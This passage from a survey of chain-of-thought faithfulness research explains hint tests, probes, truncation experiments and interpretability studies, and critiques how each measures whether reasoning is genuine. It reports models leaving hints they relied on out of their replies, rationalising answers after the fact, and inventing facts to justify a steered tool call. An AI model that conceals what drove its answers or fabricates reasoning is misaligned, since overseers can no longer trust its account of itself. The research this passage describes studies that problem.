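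Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size only weakly predicted it.

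The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and the grading method. Besides the Claude judge, Young used a two-stage procedure. It first searched the chains for phrases such as "the professor believes", then passed only the remaining chains to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
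| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models almost always acknowledged the professor hint according to the phrase search, but did so about half the time according to the Claude judge. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the chain relied on the professor to reach its answer. A chain that reads "the professor says B, but let me check for myself", followed by a bad argument for B, counts as an acknowledgment in the phrase search but may well not count with the judge.

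Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, though Young thinks the ranking of the models is stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, and Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints. So a model's faithfulness rate means little unless it is quoted with the hints and the judge that produced it.

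A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final replies, so a user who reads only the reply will usually not learn about the hint. It appeared in 93% of the chains from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and in none of that model's replies. Young calls this suppression, which is a strong word because a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the chain anyway.

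### Leaving out a cause

All of these results are open to an objection. Suppose the professor's opinion makes the model less careful. It tries 2, 3 and 5, stops there because B already seems likely, and bases its answer of B on those three divisions. The divisions then did produce the answer, and the chain describes them accurately, leaving out only why the model stopped so early. People often leave out this sort of thing. A chess player who hears that there is a winning move might look harder, find it, and explain it only by the position on the board.

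The same text would be inaccurate for a model that had only copied the professor's answer, but it would get the same mark in both cases. Young cites work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and accepts that text-based grading may miss some indirect acknowledgments.

The omission still matters despite this objection, because someone who wants to know why the model got the question wrong needs to hear about the professor either way. But a low score on the hint test is stronger evidence that chains are incomplete than that they are false.

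Young reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may not mention a helpful hint because it can confirm the hinted answer itself.

### Is the river south of the salt flat?

A chain that contradicts what the same model writes elsewhere is harder to excuse. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions without planting anything in the prompt. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be Yes and the other No.

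One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, so the answer is No. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 attempts. The same two facts show that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In the chain the researchers print, its reason was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Either chain would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

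The full test had 4,834 pairs and 15 leading models of the time, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The version it did worse on was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

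GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude did slightly worse with the largest budget because it made up reasons for a Yes or a No on some questions it had declined to answer with the small one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also acknowledged only a quarter of its hints. The two results are compatible because the rates have different denominators. The hint test counts only cases in which something has already swayed the model, while the reversed questions count every pair, including the great majority on which the model knew the answer. The 0.04% rate shows that this kind of contradiction was very rare in Claude, but not how often Claude would have mentioned the lean when there was one. The 50-point condition also excludes milder cases.

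Arcuschin and colleagues consider another explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. A model that gives a film different release dates in two chains may be accurately reporting what it recalled each time. The researchers doubt that this explains all the errors, because the errors line up with the model's general bias, and because they found traces of that bias in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began. The river example supports their doubt better than the film examples do, because Gemini had the right locations both times but changed the standard it applied to them.

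### Cutting the chain short and planting mistakes

A researcher can also change the steps in the chain, rather than the question, and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (Lanham et al., 2023) describes two experiments that altered a model's written reasoning. In one, the researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence of a six-sentence chain as after the whole chain, the last five sentences probably didn't affect the answer. In the other, a second model put a mistake in one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

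One problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model carried on to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. So it was using the number in the text. (It was a close thing, though. The option nearest to 6% is in fact 7.2%, and if the model had picked that, the test would have recorded that the mistake made no difference.)

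The table gives results for four of the tasks. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic from a civil-service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
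| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model hardly used its chain of thought on the science questions, which it answered correctly 96% of the time without one. On the logic questions, the chain often changed the answer without improving accuracy, so a model's reasoning can evidently lead it to worse answers as well as better ones.

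Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each chain. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on hidden information in the wording that rewording would destroy. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their chains than smaller ones did. The researchers describe this as less faithful reasoning, but it would also happen if larger models could answer more of the questions without a chain.

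As with the altered 68 in 17 × 24, an unchanged answer may also mean that the model corrected the planted mistake.

### Steps that barely move the answer

Cutting a chain tests everything after the cut at once. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, wanted a figure for each step. Take a chain that works out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340" and then "17 × 4 = 68". To test the second line, the researchers would change its numbers slightly, to 69 for example, demand an answer at once, and record how far the probability of the original answer, 408, moves. They would then do the same after altering the numbers in the earlier lines as well, so that the model can't get its answer from those. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

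score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

If the probability of 408 fell from 98% to 90% in the intact chain and from 30% to 26% in the altered one, the score would be ½ × (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.06.

Most real steps score far lower. Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it shifts the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point. A later revision of the paper tested newer models on a set of competition problems. Nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

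These shares are meaningful only if the score is more than noise, so the team also deleted steps in bulk. Accuracy stayed largely intact when they deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring ones. This is better evidence than any single score, because removing half the chain also removes many of the places where the model could have recovered the same information.

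"Decorative" may still be too harsh a word. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reduces chains to the steps that a model needs to keep its answer. The removed steps are often optional checks, second derivations, caveats or paraphrases. A check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged. In one case, however, Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier numbers but kept a correct self-check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

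The method works by shifting numbers, so it suits arithmetic steps better than strategic ones such as "let's look for a symmetry", which contain no numbers. The researchers present it as a rough probe that may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

All of this requires access to a model's probabilities, which the companies behind the leading models mostly don't provide. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use a test that works on any model in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They delete one sentence of a model's reasoning, show it the rest, and see whether it still gives the same answer. The model's "necessity" is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also show the model one sentence by itself, and its "sufficiency" is the share of sentences that are enough to recover the answer.

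They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. Necessity was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 when it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and under 15% for Claude Opus 4.6 on every task. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it was between 74% and 88% on five of the six tasks. They conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks explains the difference between models.

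The low figures are believable but less damning than they seem, because the prompt that contains the model's remaining sentences also repeats the review. One of the reviews is "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 doesn't need reasoning to classify it as negative. Claude's necessity was 3% on reviews with a single signal but 35% on reviews the researchers wrote with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story.

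The high figures are hard to believe. On the film reviews, o4-mini's sufficiency was 1.6%, which means it almost never repeated its original answer when given the whole review and one sentence of its own reasoning. There were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have matched the original 50% of the time. Most likely, the software often found no readable answer in o4-mini's replies and counted this as a change. A similar error had already occurred in the study, when Claude's answers on another task were misread and its necessity was put at 73% instead of the correct 3.5%.

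The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, the study's example of a model that needs its chain of reasoning but not any particular step. Kimi got 0% of the film reviews right when it had to answer in one word. The researchers tried three prompt formats and concluded that Kimi really can't do the task without reasoning, but random guessing would get about half the reviews right.

A more general problem affects every test that alters one step. A chain often contains the same information twice, and the model can also work it out again from the question. Deleting one copy then changes nothing, even if the model was using it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step hardly ever had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to such redundancy. The study therefore removes whole groups of steps.

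Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be no higher than 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require a thousand routes, which is absurd. But under their inequality, a thousand is the most routes that a necessity of 0.1% allows, and two are enough to explain a figure that low. If each of two routes leads to the answer by itself, deleting a single step never changes the answer, and necessity is zero. When the question is about a film review, the model can use the review itself as one of the two routes.

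### Two checks in a geometry problem

Another drawback of altered text is that the model didn't write it. A chain that breaks off mid-argument, or contains a number the model would never have produced, may make the model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by leaving the chain unaltered. They stop the model after each step, have it continue from there many times, and count how often it reaches its original answer.

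Call the text so far s, and let V(s) be the probability that the model, continuing from s, reaches that answer. The importance of the next step, a, is the amount by which it changes this probability:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the step's advantage. It is positive if the step made the eventual answer more likely, negative if the step made it less likely, and zero if the model would have reached that answer anyway.

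Their main example is a long chain of thought about a competition geometry problem. The model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and rechecks it. Some 85 steps later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. Checking the setup had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer. Checking point A uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94% (roughly 26 and 47 of 50 continuations), an advantage of 0.42.

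Few steps are nearly this important, and small effects are hard to measure. If the true probability is 50%, two batches of 50 continuations will often differ by 10 points through luck. The researchers therefore looked for lasting jumps in the probability, pooling the results from all the steps on either side. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have moved the probability by more than 10 points. When they split the continuations into two halves, 97% to 99% of the consequential steps in one half held up in the other. With a simpler method that compared each step only with its neighbour, 10% to 36% held up. In the chains of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 1.8% of the steps were consequential with its thinking mode off, and fewer with it on.

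Du and colleagues tested whether models can spot these steps by reading. They showed four open models of up to 32 billion parameters the question and the full response, and asked them to rate the importance of each step. The best model scored 0.065 on a scale where a random ranking gets about 0.02 and a perfect judge would get about 0.6, because the measurements themselves are noisy.

Judges that the team had trained for the job did better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the top 0.5% of steps they picked in those responses, 55% to 60% were consequential, about the maximum possible given the noise. In responses that ended in a correct answer, 8% to 16% were consequential, when the maximum possible was 72%. Part of the reason is probably that a model without a thinking mode often gives a wrong answer in the last line that doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and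 a judge can easily find the last line.

None of these judges was a leading model, and the chains came from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so stronger judges might do better. But there is a limit to how well any judge can do from a transcript, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would have done without it, and a transcript shows only what the model did. The check of point A had an advantage of 42 points because the model would have gone wrong nearly half the time without it. If a stronger model wrote the identical sentence but would almost certainly have caught the sign error later anyway, the step's advantage would be close to zero.

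The team also ran a version of the hint test. They took 100 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones where readers had overwhelmingly said yes. Without a hint, Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode cleared the poster 37% of the time. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, it did so 95% of the time, and the share of chains with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In one chain, the model alternates for paragraphs between defending and criticizing a cruel joke, mentions the expert, and clears the poster, but the probability of that verdict had been close to 100% from the start. This chain would get credit on a hint test for mentioning the expert, even though the sentence that does so made no difference to the verdict.

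### Routine steps and rare insights

A model may need a step even if that step has no advantage. In the five-cups example, a model that can write out a thousand rearrangements without error will reach the right final arrangement from any row. V is therefore 1 throughout and every row has an advantage of zero, yet without the rows the model would be guessing. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical formula that a model evaluates piece by piece. They regard this as a feature of the measure, since such steps add nothing to what one could already predict.

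They don't always keep to that reading. Turning on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode raised the share of responses that were already likely to succeed at the first step from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But V measures what happens when the model writes the rest of its chain, so a high V at the start means that the model will reliably solve the problem by reasoning about it, not that it has already solved it.

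Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are more careful about this in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They track nearly the same quantity, the probability of reaching the correct answer, and note that this probability could stay flat during a long multiplication that the model never gets wrong but still has to do. The table compares the results that the two kinds of experiment would give in four simple cases.

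| What the model is doing | Its answer after someone alters or deletes the step | The step's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering 408 and writing out the sum for show | Stays the same | About zero |
| Adding 340 and 68, in a sum it could easily redo from the question | Usually stays the same | About zero |
| Writing out a thousand cup rearrangements without a slip | Changes, if it must answer at once | About zero |
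| Finding a sign error that it would often have missed | Changes, unless it finds the error again | Large |

Some steps clearly matter, for reasons a person can follow. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a 1989 contest problem that asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. The calculation is tedious by hand unless one notices that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)². With n = 28, the answer is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. In chains for hard contest problems, they found that the probability of success rose sharply at insights of this kind. It also rose at some steps that look trivial, and some long detours lowered it. In some chains from small models, the probability stayed near zero until the end, when the model guessed the right answer.

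They then gave the opening part of a strong model's chain to a weaker model. As little as 20% of the chain let the weaker model solve problems it had previously failed, even when the two models came from different companies. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, did much better with part of a chain by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. If only the model that wrote a chain could decode its useful part, the chain should help another company's model very little. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from content that other models can use, and in cases like the identity above, people can use it too.

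Neither kind of experiment can show whether the model remembered 408 or calculated it and could easily calculate it again. In both cases, the chain is the same, and the answer stays the same after every change to the chain.

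## Evidence from inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, can answer 36 + 59 without writing any steps. If someone asks how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries to the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model used a different method. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two together gave 95.

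Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the rough estimate at about 92. The nearest numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer. (A third mechanism, for the last two digits, also pointed to 95.)

The school method is a valid derivation of 95 and a plausible account of how the model reached it, but the model did not compute the sum that way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for computing them internally. Beckmann and Queloz see some resemblance to carrying in the mechanisms for the final digits, so the model's explanation is not entirely wrong. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the example can't show that steps written before an answer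 are unfaithful. But altering the text could not have revealed the mismatch, because the model wrote no steps before the answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute for each token. They are hard to interpret directly because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the research behind Anthropic's article, uses a substitute network trained to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

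Circuit tracing means working out which features influence which others on the way to an output. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". In the substitute network, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this pathway in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", so it had been using the state as an intermediate step, although it also used a shortcut.

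Researchers can use the same technique to check written reasoning. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written steps implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead there. This backwards working is stronger evidence of post-hoc rationalisation than the missing trace, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed the calculation.

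The maps gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort, and a chain of thought can run to thousands of words. Researchers studying long chains therefore ask the simpler question of how early the model has its answer.

### Three ways to read an answer early

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one piece of information in a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

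score = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means "yes", for instance that the model will answer B. To train the probe, researchers record activations on many questions, label them with the answers the model eventually gave, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels. They then test the probe on new questions.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to look for performative reasoning in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

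- A probe read the model's activations up to that point. Simple probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the team used one that learns which earlier tokens to weigh most heavily.
- The researchers cut the chain off and made the model answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, but Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

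Boppana and colleagues turned this comparison into a performativity measure. They plotted each method's accuracy against the position in the chain and subtracted the probe's slope from the text reader's. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 90% to 100% over the chain while the text reader's rises steadily from 10% to 100%, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.9, so the measure is 0.8. If both rise by 60 points, the measure is zero.

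| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the two methods improve at the same pace, even if the probe stays 10 points ahead throughout. The probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead of Gemini on the science questions too. The gap between easy and hard questions is also much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose figure for hard science is still about half its figure for recall.

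The results also depended on model size. The researchers ran the recall questions on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and became accurate mainly in the second half of the chain. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory.

### Putting on a show or checking?

A pupil who knows an answer may still go through the other options just to be careful, so reasoning that the study calls "performative" is not necessarily pretence. One of the study's examples does look like pretence, though. On a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned over 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence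 never changed.

In another example, about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence in one answer rose to 90% as the model worked through each option. At step 38, the model's reasoning reached the fact that the question was about Python 3, where the rule differs from Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction then changed. Anyone who had dismissed the reasoning after the probe reached 90% as theatre would have missed this correction.

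Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark the steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. The marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in those responses and 4.5% in the rest. They therefore tend to accompany real uncertainty, or what the researchers call shifts in the model's belief. The researchers write in their abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts, which is too strong because the rate in the confident responses was still almost half the rate in the rest.

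The link does not hold consistently at a finer scale either. The researchers checked whether marked steps and 20-point shifts in the probe's prediction tended to occur within ten steps of each other. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on recall questions, but not on science questions. For GPT-OSS, the marked steps tended to come before the shifts. The pattern also changed with the size of the window and the threshold for a shift, so a "wait" in the text is weak evidence that the model's answer is changing at that moment.

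The probe's confidence was still accurate enough to be useful. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once that confidence reached 95% preserved 97% of its performance on recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also preserved 97% of its performance and used half as many tokens.

### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer stops changing. They cut chains from three open-weight models after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, that sentence's contribution is

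Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. On a set of competition problems, the largest jump in a chain from gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest. So most of the model's rise in confidence in its final answer usually came at a single sentence rather than gradually.

The boundary came after 13–23% of the chain in many of Gemma 4's responses and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, although the model often hedges and rechecks there. To test this, they altered a fifth of the numbers in chains from gpt-oss-20b. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, compared with 61% when they came before it.

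The two conditions are not quite equivalent, because the model could still read the intact earlier part when the researchers altered the later part. When they altered the earlier part, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later working to help it recover. Altering half the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model evidently still reads the later text, even though that text may add nothing when left unaltered.

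The boundary can also be identified only in hindsight, because in many chains the model first had high confidence in a different answer and later changed it. A check after one of those early guesses could still change the answer, but it may read the same as a check after the boundary, which by definition comes after the biggest change.

### "Play Baby Shark"

Some of a model's decisions can be predicted from its activations before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, such as a search engine or a music player's controls. They trained probes to predict this from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case in which the model went on to call a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe scored the first case higher more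 than 90% of the time for both models on both test sets.

They then tried to change the decision. They averaged the activations for cases with and without a tool call, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations:

h′ = h + α(mean with tool − mean without tool).

Here h is the original list of activations and α sets the strength and direction of the push. With reasoning switched on, the strongest push flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Pushing along an unrelated direction flipped none.

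In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under the push, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the available tool was the volume control, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. Two AI judges classified the reasoning in cases like this. In one set of 58 flipped decisions on which they agreed, the model invented facts, settings or user intentions in 53, and acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds in the other five.

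So a model can write a fluent case for a decision that came from elsewhere, but it is less clear that it normally does. The researchers kept intervening on the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the flipped decisions don't isolate the effect of its state before the first word. A probe might also predict the decision just from information about the question. Some prompts listed no tools, for example, and predicting the decision there requires no insight into the model. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still have changed some decisions.

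*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that Cox and colleagues obtained similar results for final answers and could flip more than half of them. In a separate experiment, Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts. Nine of its ten correct answers came with reasoning switched on. Jo examined six of the ten, and in five the activations appeared to favour walking just before the model committed to driving. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model's early inclination need not determine its final answer.

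### Nine models and 61.9%

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the text with the model's internal state at each step, using nine open-weight models and seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, which treats the activations in a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and converts them into probabilities for the next token. If the correct answer had a probability above 30%, they counted the model as internally committed to it. They checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text.

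The alignment score is the share of steps at which these two indicators match. If the model commits at step 3 of a ten-step chain and the text first gives the answer at step 8, steps 3 to 7 are mismatches and the score is 50%. The average score was 61.9%. The team detected 168,302 mismatches and classified 58.0% of them as cases where the internal signal had stopped changing while the text went on.

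That average is a rough figure. A lens that never detected anything would still match every step before the answer appeared in the text, so it would score 70% on a chain that gave the answer only in the last three of ten steps. The measure also counts the text as having reached the answer once the answer is mentioned, even if the model is only listing possibilities. On one set of exam questions, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.895, 0.193 and 0.897. The middle model's low score seems more likely to come from a quirk of the measurement than from a difference in how that model reasons.

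All of these studies of long chains find that a model often keeps writing after its answer has stopped changing, but the researchers disagree about what determines how often this happens. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues emphasise the model family. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues did not include a set of recall questions like the one on which Boppana and colleagues found the most theatre, and they discarded every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

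Li and colleagues find that the set of problems matters more than the model. On the hard science questions that Boppana and colleagues also used, all nine models had fairly high alignment scores, between 0.70 and 0.81. But across 35 combinations of model and problem set, written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where alignment was lowest (a correlation of −0.42). This seems to contradict the finding that models reason more genuinely on hard questions. However, the correlation depends heavily on one set of planning problems, and it was not significant when calculated from ranks.

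Nor does any of this make written steps dispensable, since some problems, such as a long list of shuffles, need them in principle.

### Bridges, boards and clocks

The point at which a model settles on an answer is weak evidence of whether it understands the subject. Beckmann and Queloz address whether models understand by looking at what their activations represent. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it.

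The lowest tier is understanding concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. Other bridges activate it only weakly. When the researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore connects many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model writes.

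The next tier is tracking facts, including facts that change. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which a single move can flip many discs. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. Yet researchers could use 64 simple probes, one per square, to read from its activations whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the model suggested moves that were legal only on the altered board.

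This is a world model of the kind that Gupta and Pruthi consider insufficient for understanding a proof. The top tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, requires a compact rule that connects many facts, which goes beyond a record of how things stand. Their main example is a tiny transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

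The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. It finds the combined rotation with the school formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

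and a matching formula for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score,

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the numbers to add and each k is a speed of rotation. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because every cosine is then 1.

One speed is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from its neighbours. The network used five, but two are enough to show why several speeds help. These are the scores of three candidates for 55 + 71:

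| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 (0.998 before rounding) | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.67 |

At the slow speed, 14 is almost as good as 13, and at the fast speed, 28 is almost as good, but only 13 does well at both.

Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by disabling this circuit, and then everything else, at different points in training. The circuit formed gradually while the network still relied on memory. A training penalty on large weights later removed the memorised answers. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues observed a related change in small transformers trained to write steps. Early in training, the models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting their steps. Later, their steps and answers became consistent.

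The clock circuit is good evidence against the idea that a network trained to predict tokens can only look things up. Whether it amounts to understanding depends on which abilities understanding requires. The circuit gives the network one general ability, but Avigad's list also includes explaining a step and adapting a method when the problem changes. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this network could do either. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding "crystallised" because the circuit is fixed once training ends, and they distinguish it from the fluid ability to discover a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem.

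### A committee without a chair

Most mechanisms that researchers find inside models are less elegant than the clock. Claude adds 36 + 59 using a handful of partial methods that happen to agree. Othello-GPT also relies on local rules and signals for how late in the game it is, and it seems to use its record of the board less near the end. Critics such as Melanie Mitchell conclude that models mostly combine heuristics, rules of thumb that work in many cases without capturing why the answer is right.

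A heuristic can be right often enough to be mistaken for the real method. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes one that language models use for addition. The first digit of 147 + 256 depends on whether the tens carry. To predict this, the model uses only the tens digits, 4 + 5 = 9, and predicts no carry. But 7 + 6 = 13 carries a 1 into the tens, which makes 10, so the answer is 403 and the first digit is 4, not 3. The heuristic works reasonably well with two numbers but much less well with several, where such chains of carries are more common.

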